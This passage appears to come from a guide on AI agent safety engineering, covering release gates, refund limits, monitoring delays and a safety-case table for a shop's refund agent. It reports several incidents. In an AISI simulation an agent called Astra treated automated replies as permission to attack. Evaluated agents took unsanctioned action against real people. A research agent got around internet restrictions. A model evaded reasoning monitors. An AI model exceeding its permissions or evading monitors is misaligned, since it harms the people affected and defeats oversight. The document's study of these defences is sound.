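A team can decide that good answers don't make up for certain failures. AGO, Zeloni and colleagues' release gate for document-based assistants, has a fixed list of critical findings that includes leaked personal data and forbidden phrases. Any one of them blocks the release regardless of the other scores, even if somebody has mistakenly set that check to "observe only". AGO also never promotes a release when evidence is missing.

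Such a rule allows no leaks in the test, but a pass doesn't prove that the agent never leaks. A version that leaks an address once in 1,000 replies still has a 61% chance of passing 500 trials. The rule also needs an accurate detector. If the detector wrongly reports a leak in 0.5% of harmless replies, the rule will block a leak-free version in 92% of 500-trial tests, so a person should examine each finding before the team abandons the release.

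Limits on permissions work however often the agent fails. Suppose the shop's payment system rejects any refund above \$50 and caps the agent's total refunds at \$1,000 a day. The shop can then lose at most \$1,000 a day through the agent's refunds, whether the agent makes one mistake in a million or an attacker controls it. To rely on this limit, the shop has to test the payment system, which is ordinary software, and make sure the agent has no other way to pay out money.

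The permission must also come from someone who has considered the request. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An approval system that accepts every request after a delay would create the same problem.

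Test environments also need limits. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI says the evaluation involved seven models and 122 runs on simulated networks. It later ran Zero Energy without internet access.

Monitoring can catch some of what remains, if someone acts on its alerts. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. At the shop, about 200 customers would contact the agent in that time. A team should measure how quickly it can stop the agent. Staged rollout reduces the number of people affected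 before the agent is stopped.

The team can't simply multiply the agent's and monitor's failure rates either. If the agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 requests and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million only if the monitor misses this agent's dangerous actions at that same rate. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, especially when the agent and monitor use similar models. Some monitors read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

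### The certificate in a safety case

A *safety case* brings these measures together. AISI defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The authors state what harm they want to prevent, break the argument into claims and provide evidence for each. For the shop's refund agent, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
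| Ordinary answers are accurate enough | Reliability certificate: 474 of 500 correct, lower bound 92.9% | A new model, new products or an expired certificate |
| Wrong refunds can't cost more than \$1,000 a day | Tests of the payment system's limit | Another way for the agent to send money |
| Customers can't see each other's data | The agent's login opens only the current customer's records, and a red team failed to get around this | A flaw in the login system |
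| The agent doesn't cancel orders without permission | The order system requires a click from the customer | The agent gains the ability to click for her |
| Staff can stop the agent within ten minutes | Timed drills, including at night | Nobody is on duty |

The certificate supports only the claim about ordinary answers. The refund limit would still hold if the agent's accuracy fell to 80%, and a 99% certificate wouldn't replace that limit if it failed.

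A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the draft to someone outside the release team and asking them to find a way the agent could still do serious harm.
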